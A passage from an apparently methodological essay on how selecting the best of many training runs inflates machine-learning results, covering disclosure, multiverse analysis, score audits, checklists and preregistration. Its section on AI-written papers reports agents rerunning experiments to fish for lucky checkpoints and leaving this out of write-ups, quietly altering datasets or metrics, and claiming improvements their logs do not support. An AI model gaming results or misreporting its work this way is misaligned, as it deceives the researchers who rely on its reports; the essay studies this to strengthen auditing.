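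No paper reported everything on the list. Most gave the winning configuration, which lets others rerun it but not work out how much searching it took to find. The sample is small and old, and conferences have since begun to ask for several of these details.

Authors should also state the selection rule, meaning the metric, data and checkpoint they used to pick the winner. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether the authors used the test set to choose or switched metrics along the way.

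The number of trials should include the failed ones, because leaving them out helps the least stable methods most. Suppose method A's five scores came from ten trials, and training broke down in the other five. Someone with a budget of two trials then has a one in four chance of ending up with no working model, but the curve drawn from the five successes puts the expected best score at 76.5.

Publishing the scores of all trials is the most useful disclosure, since readers can then draw the budget curve and check the authors' choices. Omi and colleagues released all 162,864 of their trained models with their scores and hyperparameters. They used these records to check whether any search range was too narrow, in which case the best trials should crowd against its edges. The share of trials with a hyperparameter within 5% of an edge differed between the top 10% of trials and all trials by 0.1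 percentage points for the median algorithm and 4.8 for the worst.

Few authors can store that many models, but a file with one line per trial takes almost no space. *Text Generation Beyond Discrete Token Sampling*, a 2025 paper that introduces a new way of generating text, shows one use of such records. It includes a curve for searches of 1 to 15 trials, which its authors calculated from their existing grid of results.

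The min-p paper shows why complete records matter. It reported human ratings for two samplers, but its authors had collected ratings for three. The missing ratings, a third of the total, were for one of the baselines. Schaeffer and colleagues could discover the omission only because the authors had published their data. After they pointed it out, the authors added the missing ratings to a results table.

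### Multiverse analysis

Full disclosure covers the choices that the authors tried, and a multiverse analysis adds reasonable choices that they did not try. Psychologists introduced it in 2016 to recheck a study that linked women's political preferences to their menstrual cycle and relationship status. They listed the reasonable alternatives at each step of the analysis, ran every combination, and found that the result depended heavily on details such as who counted as single.

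Bell, Kampman and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse*, adapted multiverse analysis to machine learning, where hyperparameters are often continuous and nobody can run every combination. They define a search space of reasonable choices and a quantity to measure, such as the difference in accuracy between two methods. They train models at a first set of points and fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the result at untried points and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. They then choose the next points to reduce uncertainty over the whole space as much as possible. Ordinary tuning concentrates on the region that looks best, so it gives a poor picture of the rest.

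One of their case studies revisited the dispute over whether Adam or SGD with momentum trains the VGG-16 network better on CIFAR-10. Momentum was ahead over a wide range of learning rates, and Adam at very low rates and probably at very high ones. The learning rate explained about 99% of the variation, and Adam's constant ε explained almost none.

That seems to contradict the earlier experiments in which tuning ε removed Adam's disadvantage. But Adam resembles momentum when ε is large, and while one of the earlier studies used values above 10¹⁰, Bell and colleagues varied ε only between 10⁻¹¹ and 10⁻⁴. They also gave both optimizers the same learning rate at each point, although the two usually need different ones. Their map is therefore good evidence about which optimizer wins at a given learning rate, but weak evidence about which wins when each is properly tuned. They acknowledge that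 the search space is itself a choice, and reply that declaring a range makes the assumption visible so that others can extend the range.

In their other case study, they tested whether networks trained on large batches of examples do worse on new data, as several papers had reported. They varied the batch size from 16 to 8,192, along with the learning rate, the network and the dataset. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they found no consistent loss of accuracy from large batches as long as the learning rate rose with the batch size. No network learned the third dataset, so this conclusion rests on those two. Of 224 trials, 9 did not converge and 115 fell short of the required training accuracy, and Bell and colleagues reported all of these. The whole project used 1,138 hours of GPU time and cost roughly $775.

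The choice of datasets can be part of the multiverse too. Omi and colleagues drew 2,000 random subsets of 10 from their 57 continuous-control datasets. In 24.7% of the subsets, the algorithm that won on the full collection lost first place on both of their summary measures. With subsets of 20, the share was 15.5%.

#### How much agreement to expect

A sound result need not hold under every combination of analysis choices. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research*, had AI agents reanalyse 324 finance papers under 62,409 combinations in total. On average, 68% of a paper's combinations gave an effect in the published direction, but only 25% also had a p-value below 0.10. The agents may account for some of the shortfall, because they had to rebuild most of the datasets and reproduced only 42% of the original estimates. For the estimates they reproduced,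 an average of 41% of combinations met both criteria.

Gao and Xiao argue that no study is likely to hold under every defensible choice, because some choices add noise or change what the estimate measures. If reviewers demanded that a study hold under all of them, authors might report only the checks that pass. Gao and Xiao's agents fixed each list of combinations before estimating any alternative. This precaution matters in machine learning too, because authors who choose the combinations after seeing the results can cherry-pick them.

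### Letting AI agents sample the choices

Listing the reasonable choices by hand takes a lot of work and reflects one team's ideas. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, propose having AI agents do it. They tried this on a survey dataset that 42 human teams had used to study whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. They gave some agents an anti-immigration belief, others a pro-immigration belief and the rest no stated belief, and told none of them to look for a particular result. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models in ten rounds, and the software logged all of them. After another AI system rejected analyses with serious errors, 4,392 remained, and 71% of them gave a negative effect.

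They then measure how unusual a reported result t is among these analyses with what they call the m-value:

m = 2 × min(share of analyses with a result ≤ t, share with a result ≥ t).

If 50 of the 4,392 analyses gave a result at least as high as the reported one, the m-value would be 2 × 50/4,392, or 0.023. The m-value measures how unusual a result is among different analyses of the same data, whereas a p-value measures how unusual it would be if the data varied and the analysis stayed the same. If the human teams had reported typical analyses, about 5% of their results would have had an m-value below 0.05. Instead, 13.5% did. Among statistically significant results, the share was 40% for the human teams and 16.7% for the agents. Miao and colleagues read this as a sign of selective reporting. The agents' analyses cost about $100 in total.

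The m-value depends on which agents produced the analyses and on their prompts. Miao and colleagues repeated the exercise with another company's agent, and the two versions agreed on 93% of the cases with m below 0.05. But both agents worked from the same list of seven kinds of choice. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) contrasts this with *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), an experiment that gave its agents more general instructions. About a third of the 1,120 decisions recovered from those analyses fell outside the researchers' fixed list of categories, and at least one of them changed the conclusion, so even a large multiverse can miss a choice that matters.

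Miao and colleagues suggest extending the method to evaluations of AI models, where conclusions can change with the benchmark or metric, but they have not tested this. A small m-value for a winner's score would be uninformative, because the best of 100 trials is always in the extreme tail of its own search. The method makes more sense for a claim such as "A beats B", with the agents varying the datasets, metrics and search spaces.

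An m-value, small or large, also does not show whether an effect is real. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, address that question by correcting the p-value. They gave four AI agents simulated data with no real effects and asked for a compelling finding. The agents reported a significant result between 54% and 98% of the time. The researchers therefore rerun the agent on many random subsets of the data, record how often it chooses the same analysis again, and multiply the p-value by a ratio λ. The numerator of λ is the rate at which the agent chooses the analysis on subsets where the analysis looks at least as significant as it did in the reported result. The denominator is the rate at which the agent chooses it across all subsets. If λ is 2, a reported p-value of 0.03 becomes 0.06.

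In their simulations, the correction brought the rate of false findings close to the intended 5%. It works only if the agent describes its analysis accurately and the person giving the instructions does not rewrite them after seeing the results.

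## Checking a best result that someone else reports

Most readers and reviewers can't rerun a search, let alone have a team of agents analyze the data. They have the paper, perhaps some code, and a few days at most. They can still learn a lot about a winning score by asking six questions in order, since the early answers often make some of the later questions unnecessary.

### Six questions about a winning score

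First, the reader can check which data the paper used to choose the best model. If the model was chosen on validation data and then scored once on the test set, the number of trials can't have inflated the test score, and the reader can go almost straight to checking the baseline. A column headed "best test accuracy", or no mention of a validation set anywhere, is a bad sign. If the paper doesn't specify the data, the reader can usually find it in the training code, because a script that saves the best checkpoint has to measure "best" on some data.

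If the authors chose their best model by its test score, the reader needs to know how many trials they ran. A missing count is a bad sign, as is one that covers only the final grid and leaves out early exploration, crashed runs and repeated seeds. A rough estimate of the number is often enough. If the noise in the scores has a standard deviation of 0.25 points, luck adds about 0.47 points to the best of 20 equally good trials, 0.54 to the best of 40 and 0.61 to the best of 80. An accurate estimate of the noise matters more, since the overstatement is proportional to it.

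The next thing to check is who tuned the baseline, and how much. The comparison is least fair when the new method had a full search and the baseline was run with default settings or its score was copied from an older paper. A statement that every method was tuned "carefully" doesn't give the reader enough information to judge this. A reader who can't find the baseline's tuning budget can look up the same baseline in other people's papers. If one of them reports a clearly better score on the same data split, part of the claimed gain comes from poor tuning of the baseline.

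The error bar comes next, because the reader needs the standard deviation between runs to estimate how much luck to expect. The error bar is inadequate if the paper doesn't define the ± sign, or if the spread comes from testing one trained model on the same questions several times when the claim is about a training method. A standard error is enough if the paper also gives the number of runs. For example, a standard error of 0.08 from ten runs means a standard deviation of about 0.25 (0.08 × √10).

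A row in a results table often reports one method's scores on several datasets, each from a different configuration. This is legitimate if the researchers chose each configuration on that dataset's validation data and gave the baseline the same freedom. If they chose on test data, separate choices for each dataset overstate the results much more than a single choice for all of them. Suppose 20 configurations are equally good and each score has noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. Picking the best configuration separately on each of five datasets overstates the average score by 0.93 points, on average. Picking the one with the best average over all five overstates it by only 0.42, because averaging five scores reduces the noise. An appendix that lists a different seed or number of training steps for each dataset, without explanation, is grounds for suspicion.

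Finally, do logs exist? A good set has one line for every trial, including failed ones, with its settings, seed and scores. A log of only the winning run is a bad answer, as is a promise to share the data on request. Without logs, the reader has to take the other five answers on trust.

If the model is public, an outside rerun can partly make up for missing logs. The research group Epoch AI did this for GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. The developers' reported scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen 3 were 1.6 and 0.4 points above Epoch's, and the one for Mistral Large was 2.7 points below, all within about one standard error. Epoch had earlier found a larger gap for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, measuring 55% ± 3 over 16 runs where Anthropic had reported 65%. Epoch attributed the gap to differences in how the two tests were run, such as the prompt and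 the temperature, which developers often don't report. A failed rerun is therefore a reason to ask for the settings, but not yet evidence that anyone picked a lucky run.

### Auditing a gain of 0.6 points

Suppose a paper reports that its method beats the baseline by 0.6 points, using the configuration with the highest test score of the 40 tried. The run-to-run standard deviation is 0.25 points.

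If all 40 configurations were exactly as good as the baseline, the best one would still score 0.54 points (2.16 standard deviations) above it on average, which is nearly the whole reported gain.

A reader can also calculate how often a gain of 0.6 would occur by chance. That gain is 2.4 standard deviations, and a single trial has a 0.8% chance of exceeding it. The chance that none of the 40 trials does is 0.992^40, or about 72%, so luck alone would produce a gain at least this large about 28% of the time. This assumes an accurate estimate of the baseline's average, for example from many runs. If the baseline was run only once, its score may be low by chance, and the figure rises to 41%.

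The calculation shows only that the result is compatible with no gain, which is not enough to reject the claim. A few more facts could strengthen or weaken it.

The most useful detail is how much the 40 scores differ. The wider their spread, the less luck contributed to the winner's score. The last column of the table subtracts the average contribution of luck from the reported 0.6 points.

| Standard deviation of the 40 scores | Standard deviation of true quality | Average luck in the winner's score | What is left of the gain |
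|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.54 | 0.06 |
| 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| 1.03 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.47 |

In the last row, the average trial would be about 1.6 points worse than the baseline, which is normal for a search over wide ranges. A reader can't distinguish these cases using the paper's headline numbers, but could if the paper also reported the spread of its 40 scores, which the authors can calculate from data they already have.

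The reader also needs to know whether the baseline was selected the same way. If it was also the best of 40 trials scored on the test set, luck raises both scores by about the same amount and mostly cancels when they are compared. If all 80 trials are equally good, the gap between the two winners has a standard deviation of only about 0.17 points. A gap of 0.6 points would be 3.5 times that, so luck would be a poor explanation.

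The estimate of luck also depends on how the paper measured the 0.25. If that figure comes from only three seeds, the true one could easily be 0.15 or 0.40, and luck would then account for 0.32 or 0.86 points. If the paper drew new test examples for each of those runs, the 0.25 includes noise from the choice of examples. That choice is the same for all 40 trials, so the estimate of 0.54 would be too high.

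The count of 40 may also be too low. If the authors ran each configuration with three seeds and kept the best seed, they had 120 scores to choose from, and luck alone would give a best score of about 0.64.

If the authors can't answer these questions, they can retrain the winner and the baseline with new seeds and score them on examples that weren't used to choose the winner. Eleven runs of each would give them an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 0.3 points. Until then, a reviewer can fairly write that the paper does not establish the gain, but the evidence doesn't show that there is no gain.

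### Papers that AI agents write

An AI research agent, a system that writes code, runs experiments and drafts the paper itself, may run many more than 40 trials without anyone watching. With the same noise of 0.25 points, the best of 400 trials that are all truly equal to the baseline would look about 0.74 points better than it.

#### Reruns in InnovationEval

Epoch AI's InnovationEval tests whether an agent can invent a machine learning method as good as one from a recent human paper. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave two models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 hours of GPU time each to find a new technique for post-training (further training of a model that has already learned from a large body of text) that would beat a strong baseline. The standard for comparison was SDPO, the human paper's technique. Neither model had seen that paper or had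 internet access.

Neither model came close to SDPO. When they struggled, both repeated nearly identical training runs. Choosing the best of these runs is a deliberate case of the winner's curse with equal trials. Owen and Bye found in the transcripts that both models had recognized that the reruns would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Discussing the same experiment in *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) add that the models submitted the best result for each dataset, so the luck did not average out across datasets as it would have if one run had supplied every score.

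Very little of this appeared in the write-ups. Fable 5 mentioned the reruns in passing, and only for some of its metrics. Sol left them out, so a reviewer with only Sol's write-up would have had no reason to ask about them.

Owen and Bye then excluded the gains that came from rerunning. Fable 5's technique gave no improvement. Sol's gave 35% of SDPO's improvement on a generous reading, but it also slowed training. When they compared the methods at similar training times and counted only the part of Sol's method that the rules allowed, the figure fell to 15%, and Sol seems to have got that by copying earlier methods. They don't know whether the models meant to cheat, were confused or were inconsistent. They tested two models on one task, so the result shows that agents can do this but gives little evidence of how often they do.

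Software can make it harder to report a lucky run as a real improvement. Prime Intellect, a company that had agents search for ways to train a small language model in fewer steps, wrote a rulebook that counts a record only if the average loss (the model's error on validation data) is below a target by a statistically significant margin. An agent that tries hundreds of changes against the same validation data can still overfit to it.

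#### Systems that choose by test score

In InnovationEval the selection came from the agents' own decisions, but it can also come from the design of the software. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that carry out a whole research project and write it up.

They invented a task that the underlying language models couldn't have seen in training. Each example is a row of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule, such as "exactly three triangles, and the fourth shape is red", decides whether the right label is accept or reject. To check whether the systems used test answers in training, they flipped 20% or 30% of the labels. A system that had learned the rule perfectly would then score only 80% or 70%, and a clearly higher score would suggest that test answers had leaked into training.

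Neither system peeked at the test data in this way, but both use an internal reward to decide which experiments go into the paper, and in both the reward had access to the test results. It favoured experiments with strong test scores, even when their training or validation scores were weak. This is test-tuning, which can happen without any agent intending it. Developers could prevent it by hiding the test scores from the step that picks the experiments, as Hambardzumyan and colleagues did with their competition agent.

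Luo and colleagues found other choices that readers of the finished papers would miss. Both systems sometimes made up their own datasets, or used only part of the ones they received, without saying so in the paper. When allowed to choose four of 20 datasets, they tended to pick those on which earlier methods had scored well, or the first few on the list. The researchers found no sign that the systems picked metrics to make their results look better, though they sometimes replaced the requested metric with another.

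The study also gives the best evidence for asking about logs. Luo and colleagues had a language model audit the systems' work for such flaws. The auditor was right 51% of the time with only the finished paper, which is about chance, and 74% of the time with the logs and code. Because about one verdict in four was still wrong, an automatic audit is better for deciding where a person should look than for accusing anyone.

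#### Two case studies without it

At least one close study of agents did not find selective reporting. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent system running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the agent's papers and rejected both, with overall marks of 2 and 1 out of 6.

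Kirgis and colleagues went through the logs and listed five recurring failures: poor judgment about what is publishable, uncreative responses to design flaws, reluctance to abandon dead ends, poor use of time and money, and drifting away from instructions. They did not list results made to look better than they were. 虎嗅网's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of *Nature*'s report on the study, adds that the system ran hundreds of experiments within days, caught its own hallucinations and did not exploit loopholes in its task.

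The papers had weaknesses that a reader could see. The agents presented negative results from small experiments as real findings, and they mostly added caveats when AI reviewers criticized the work. One likely reason for the difference from InnovationEval is that these agents had an open question to answer, while the InnovationEval agents had a score to raise and so a reason to rerun experiments until it improved. Nobody has tested this explanation. Two projects are also very few. If agents reported selectively in 30% of projects, two projects in a row without selective reporting would still happen about half the time.

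*Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) analysed a larger sample, the records of 119 agent runs on 12 tasks in language model post-training, chip design and training speed. Only 16% to 29% of the improvements that agents claimed were real when checked against the logged results. The paper also counted how often agents manipulated the evaluation, for example by training on test questions or picking a seed by its score. A run with k offences scores 1/(1 + k), so a run with none scores 1. On the post-training tasks, GPT-5.5 averaged 0.96 over 12 runs, which corresponds to a single offence. GLM-5.2 had the lowest average, 0.77, so between three and five of its 12 runs must have included an offence.

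An AI judge decided what counted as an offence, so these counts are approximate. Still, they suggest that agents claim nonexistent improvements much more often than they break the rules outright. A rule against cheating wouldn't catch an agent that mistakes noise for progress and reports it sincerely.

### Tracing a number to its run

When a number in an agent's paper has no support, people tend to assume the agent made it up. Alfaqeeh and colleagues tested this assumption on papers from *Into the Unknown*, a benchmark in which nine agents each wrote follow-up papers to 15 recent studies in fields such as quantum computing and materials science. An AI judge had audited all 135 papers for integrity and passed only 21. The benchmark's makers had also published every file the agents left behind.

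The researchers took 256 numbers from 18 of the papers and searched the files for the source of each. Of these, 45 were settings or other numbers that weren't results. They traced 158 of the other 211 to the result the agent described. Another 47 were in the files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run, and only 6 had no source. After correcting for how they drew the sample, they estimate that about four in five unsupported numbers exist in the files but belong to a different result.

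| What the agent reported | Where the number came from |
|---|---|
| An error of 0.045 for the new method | A standard deviation from a different run |
| A fidelity of 0.9992 for the new method | The baseline's run |
| An average over three seeds | One seed |
| An overhead multiplier of 1.57 | A timing of 1.57 seconds |

The second and third rows matter most for a comparison of tuned methods, because one gives the new method the baseline's score and the other leaves out the run-to-run variation. The six numbers without a source were not necessarily invented. Some were quoted from earlier literature, and the agent may have calculated others while writing and never saved them.

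To do this at scale, Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that contains no language model. For each number in a paper it does the following:

1. Find every entry in the result files that rounds to the reported number.
2. Score each match by how many words its label shares with the text around the number in the paper.
3. Repeat the scoring for up to ten decoys, which are slightly higher or lower values, and certify the number only if its own score passes a fixed threshold and beats every decoy's.

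The first step is almost useless on its own. It accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers, because an agent's files hold so many values that nearly any number matches one of them. In one paper, a reported result of 0.1000 matched 24 entries, and the closest match was a training setting.

With all three steps, the program certified 85 of the 211 numbers, and people had independently traced 78 of those, or 92%. It certifies only about a quarter of the results in a typical paper. Most of the numbers it did not certify were also traceable, 57% in one sample and 72% in another, so a missing certificate is very weak evidence against a number. A language model given the same evidence recognized nearly all the traceable numbers but also accepted 19 of the 47 misplaced ones. On the part of the sample not used to tune either one, the program and the model were right on 51 of the 52 numbers they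 both accepted.

Two members of the research team did the labelling, and all the papers come from one benchmark, so the four-in-five figure may not hold elsewhere. Verdicts on whole papers are less stable. A second AI judge regraded 30 papers and passed 12, whereas the first had passed 6.

A certificate confirms that a number came from the run the agent described, but not that the experiment was sound. It also can't detect the winner's curse, because the best of 40 equal trials is a real result, and an agent that labels it correctly will get it certified. The first AI judge looked for selective reporting and found it in only 5% of its checks, while it found numbers it couldn't trace in 38%. But a judge can find selection only if the files include the rejected runs.

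An auditor looking for selection therefore has to count the runs in the logs that differ only in their seed instead, and compare the reported score with the average score of those runs. In the example of the 0.6-point gain, the log would also show the true number of trials and the spread of their scores. This works only if the log is complete. An agent that keeps its own log can leave runs out or delete them, so the software that runs the agent should write the log somewhere the agent can't edit it.

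## What conferences and journals require, and whether it works

Authors can refuse a reader's request for a complete log. Conferences and journals have more power because they decide which papers to publish. Since 2019, several have set rules for how authors report experiments.

### What the rules demand

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, started a reproducibility programme in 2019, led by Joelle Pineau. It included a policy that encouraged authors to share code, a checklist to complete at submission, and a challenge in which volunteers tried to reproduce accepted papers. NeurIPS introduced a broader checklist in 2021, and the organizers said they had taken some of its wording from the earlier one (NeurIPS, 2021).

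Authors now answer the 16 questions on the NeurIPS checklist with yes, no or n/a, and can add a sentence or two of justification. According to its current guidelines, NeurIPS rejects a paper without review if the checklist is missing. AISTATS, another machine learning conference, lets authors add the checklist during the review period and requires it only for the final version.

NeurIPS asks authors to explain how they chose their hyperparameters, and an honest answer would reveal any tuning on the test set. It also asks whether the paper's error bars are "suitably and correctly defined". Under its guidelines, authors should state what varied between runs, how they calculated the bars, and whether the bars show a standard deviation or a standard error.

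A question about computing resources can expose a hidden search for the best result. Authors should disclose whether the whole project, including failed experiments, took more computing than the experiments in the paper. If the final run took 10 GPU-hours and the project took 2,000, the authors could have run up to 200 trials of that size. With a run-to-run standard deviation of 0.25 points, the best of 200 equally good trials would score about 0.69 points above their true average.

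NeurIPS does not ask for the number of trials, but other checklists do. The checklist accompanying *Automated Reproducibility Has a Problem Statement Problem* (2026) requires the "number and range of values tried" for each hyperparameter during the paper's development, the criterion for choosing the final setting, and the number of runs behind each result. If a paper lists five values for each of three hyperparameters, a reader knows that a full grid would have had 125 configurations.

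The *Reproducibility Checklist* used in 2021 by NAACL, a language-processing conference, included the "corresponding validation performance for each reported test result". This helps readers detect tuning on the test set. Suppose researchers try 40 equally good configurations and the noise in each score is 0.25 points. If they choose by validation score, the winner's validation score will be about 0.54 points higher than its test score on average. If they choose by test score, its test score will be higher by the same amount on average. The validation and test sets may also differ in difficulty, so readers can check whether the baseline shows the same gap.

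The demand for validation scores came from a proposal by Dodge and colleagues. The *Responsible NLP Research checklist* that authors now fill in for ACL Rolling Review also draws on their work.

*REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) is a 32-question checklist for researchers outside machine learning who use a model's performance as evidence for a scientific claim, such as how predictable children's life outcomes are. Nineteen researchers from several disciplines agreed on the questions. Authors can use the checklist to check their own work, referees can request it, and journals can make it compulsory. The template covers the range of hyperparameters and why it is reasonable, the method for choosing the best configuration, and evidence that modelling steps "only use information from the training dataset". Authors must also justify their baselines and explain how they calculated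 uncertainty.

| Demand | Source | What it would catch | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| How authors chose hyperparameters | NeurIPS | Test-tuning | The length of the search |
| Number of values tried | *Automated Reproducibility Has a Problem Statement Problem* | Picking the winner of a long search | Extra seeds for each configuration |
| Validation score beside each test score | NAACL | Test-tuning | An undertuned baseline |
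| What the error bars cover | NeurIPS | Missing variance | Error bars around a selected winner |
| Modelling steps use only training data | Kapoor and colleagues | Test-tuning | The length of the search |
| Justification of baselines | Kapoor and colleagues | Weak or outdated baselines | A good baseline with too few trials |

Unequal tuning is the least covered of these problems. Neither NeurIPS nor Kapoor and colleagues ask how many trials the baseline received, although that number would let readers check whether the comparison was fair.

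### Pleading cost

Researchers with little computing power object that rules about repeated runs favour rich laboratories. Running every experiment five times is easy for a company with thousands of GPUs but may be impossible for a doctoral student. NeurIPS makes allowance for this. Its guidelines' example of a proper justification for answering "no" on the checklist is that error bars "would be too computationally expensive", the same words NeurIPS (2022) used. A "no" is generally not grounds for rejection, though reviewers may take the checklist into account.

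Authors do use this excuse, and they answer the question in other ways too.

| Paper | Answer | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| *Bidirectional Representations Augmented Autoregressive Biological Sequence Generation* (2025) | No | The authors ran each main experiment once because of cost |
| *Feature Information Dynamics in Diffusion* (2026) | No | Each of four comparisons needs four large models, so repeated seeds would exceed the budget |
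| *SHARP* (2025) | No | The results tables contain no error bars |
| Wyder, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Common Task Framework For a Critical Evaluation of Scientific Machine Learning Algorithms* | Yes | Error bars were "widely omitted", but the main results give means and standard deviations over five runs |
| Eve and colleagues | Yes | Each seed changes the data, the splits and the training randomness |

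The third answer only repeats the "no". The second is the most useful of the refusals because it states the cost and the paper lists the missing runs as a limitation. Even so, repeating just one of the four comparisons twice would have given a rough estimate of the noise. It would have added eight models to the 16 already trained, or about 50% more computing.

Wyder and colleagues answered "yes" on the checklist, but there is probably a mistake in their calculation or their main table. The table gives the LSTM an average score of 64.54 with a standard deviation of 0.00, although several of the twelve scores behind that average have standard deviations above 10 points. Eve and colleagues explain how they calculated their intervals and also tested them. Their nominal 95% intervals contained the true value 90.0% of the time with 50 seeds and 93.3% with 200.

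We can't estimate from these five examples how common each kind of answer is, but they show that a reader has to look at the justification and ignore the "yes" or "no".

Authors who can't afford repeated runs can make a weaker claim instead. *RECLAIM* did not repeat any agent's run, and it left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of cost. It therefore draws conclusions only from large gaps between agents and does not rank those with similar scores. Limiting claims in this way costs nothing, nor does disclosing the number of trials or the selection rule, so a small laboratory can still meet the requirements that matter most for the winner's curse.

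### Is the checklist just bureaucracy?

Recht (2025), in *standard error of what now*, attacks the NeurIPS checklist as a set of arbitrary rules for approving papers. The checklist is now 3,800 words long, twice its original length, and has three times as many items. The 2021 version had one line on error bars, which Recht considers a fair question because it is good to know whether a result is stable. By 2024 the organizers had added advice on normal distributions, asymmetric errors and the difference between one and two standard deviations. Recht argues that nobody has shown that any of this improves the submissions, and that the field's biggest advances came from intuition. For a 15-question exam, Recht would rather look at the answers than calculate a standard error.

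Most papers with a results table claim that one training method beats another, and reading the models' answers is a poor way to check that, though it does help show whether a model can solve a hard problem at all. STILL-3's six-point gain on the 2024 mathematics exam mostly disappeared on the 2025 exam, and nobody could have predicted that from the 2024 answers.

Some statisticians also dislike the checklist. Andrew Gelman, commenting on a blog post by Jessica Hullman (2025), *Opportunities for interpretable statistics for large language models*, calls it "a nightmare of bureaucratic red tape". He thinks checklists can be useful, depending on what is in them, and that one bad example does not make statistics arbitrary. Another commenter objects that error bars measure only sampling noise and can make weak evidence look rigorous, because they leave out larger errors such as the difference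 between a benchmark and the way people actually use a model. Someone replying agrees that this is a danger but points out that critics of the checklist rarely propose another way to make authors' claims match their evidence.

Recht's alternative, in *metascience of pull requests* (2025), is a single mandate for openness in code, data and models. NeurIPS encourages authors to release code but does not require it, and Recht suspects this is because many papers come from private companies. Released code would help, since readers could see which data a script uses to pick the best checkpoint. But *Mutation Testing for Reproducibility Safeguards in Machine Learning Research Software* (2026) cites Raff's earlier finding that having the code does not by itself determine whether others can independently reproduce a result. Code for the final experiment also doesn't reveal the 39 configurations that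 the authors tried and dropped, so openness would have to include the logs.

### Fixing the analysis in advance

Researchers preregister a study by publicly recording their hypotheses, methods and planned analysis before they collect any data. Readers can then tell if the researchers switched to an analysis that gave a nicer result. Medical researchers have long had to register clinical trials, and the American registry, which opened in 2000, has over half a million entries. Psychologists and other social scientists began preregistering later, in response to growing evidence that many of their published findings were unreliable. In 2015, a large project that repeated published studies found significant results in only 36% of the replications, compared with 97% of the originals, and the effects were about half as large.

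Preregistered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results than other studies. This is consistent with preregistration reducing selective reporting, but researchers who volunteer to preregister may also be more careful to begin with.

In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (June 2026), Michelle Vaccaro proposed extending preregistration to experiments in which AI agents replace human participants. Vaccaro simulated a study of anchoring, the tendency to give an estimate close to a number one has just seen. Across 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and analysis, the effect ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. A researcher could have picked three models that all showed human-like anchoring and presented them as a robustness check.

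Vaccaro's template requires the exact model version, every prompt in full, the settings, the main outcome, the statistical test and the rules for discarding responses. Researchers who plan to test several models must list them beforehand and report all the results. They must also disclose their pilot work, including how many prompts they tried and which models they tested. This would help expose the practice of reporting only the best result, because a reader who learns that the researchers tried fifteen prompts can discount the result.

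Vaccaro rejects the objection that preregistration is pointless when an experiment costs a dollar and takes half a minute, arguing that an unreported search is easiest when experiments are cheap. Researchers could also explore first and register only the version that worked. The template makes that riskier, because they would have to lie about the pilot work and falsely confirm that they had not yet collected data, but it can't stop someone who is willing to lie.

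A more serious objection is that much of machine learning consists of trying things to see what happens, and requiring a plan for everything would slow it down or produce fictional plans. Gelman values preregistration but would not make it compulsory. Vaccaro would let researchers explore freely as long as they label the results as exploratory, and would allow plans in stages with decision rules, such as making the questions harder if pilot accuracy exceeds 90%.

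Vaccaro regards ordinary benchmark comparisons as less vulnerable because fixed test sets and standard metrics leave researchers fewer choices. That seems too generous, since widening the range of one of Adam's hyperparameters was enough to reverse a comparison between optimizers. Authors could preregister the search space for each method, the tuning budget, the selection rule and the gain that will count as a success, then tune as they like within those limits. Nguyen registered the required gain before each confirmation run of the coding agent.

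### Who gets credit for checking

In reproducibility challenges, volunteers, often students, pick published papers and try to reproduce the main claims. They can catch a lucky run if they retrain the models, and unequal tuning if they also retune the baseline.

A failed attempt is hard to interpret, though. In 76 runs, the agents in *RECLAIM* carried out a paper's procedure faithfully and still got a result outside the accepted margin. The researchers could not tell whether the agent had made a mistake or the result varied with seed and hardware. They also excluded experiments that would take more than 96 hours on a high-end GPU. Any challenge that relies on volunteers has a similar limit, so compute-heavy results, which authors are least likely to have repeated themselves, also get the least outside checking.

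Researchers who find a problem may struggle to publish it. *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (2025) argues that conferences need a dedicated place for such work. It cites a paper that won a prize at ICML 2022, a leading conference, for a method of training models while protecting private data. Carlini and colleagues replied that statistical tests showed no improvement in privacy over a naive baseline, and that a standard, widely used method was better.

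The NeurIPS (2026) reviewing guidelines now describe a submission type for negative results, and tell reviewers that a paper offering new insights by evaluating existing methods is as valuable as one that introduces a new method. But a negative result has to be surprising, matter to many people and include deeper analysis than a report that an experiment did not work. The finding that a well-tuned LSTM beat newer designs would probably qualify, while a careful demonstration that a little-known method's 0.6-point gain was luck probably would not, even though most inflated results are likely to be small gains for little-known methods.

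Reviewers also have reasons to favour a high score. NeurIPS asks them, among other things, whether a submission handles a difficult task better than previous work, and the easiest way for authors to show that is a results table with their method on top. A paper that reports the average of ten runs will look worse if its rivals report their best run. NeurIPS tells reviewers not to penalize honesty about limitations, but this does not help a paper that ranks lower because it reported its results honestly.

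### Has practice changed?

Before the checklists, only 10% of the 50 papers from 2018 that Dodge and colleagues examined gave the number of trials. A survey of authors at two major conferences, NeurIPS 2019 and ICLR 2020, found that the vast majority of those with experiments tuned their hyperparameters, almost half of them by hand. Those who tuned typically adjusted three to five hyperparameters with fewer than 50 training runs and reported about four results per model. Most said they had tuned their baselines too.

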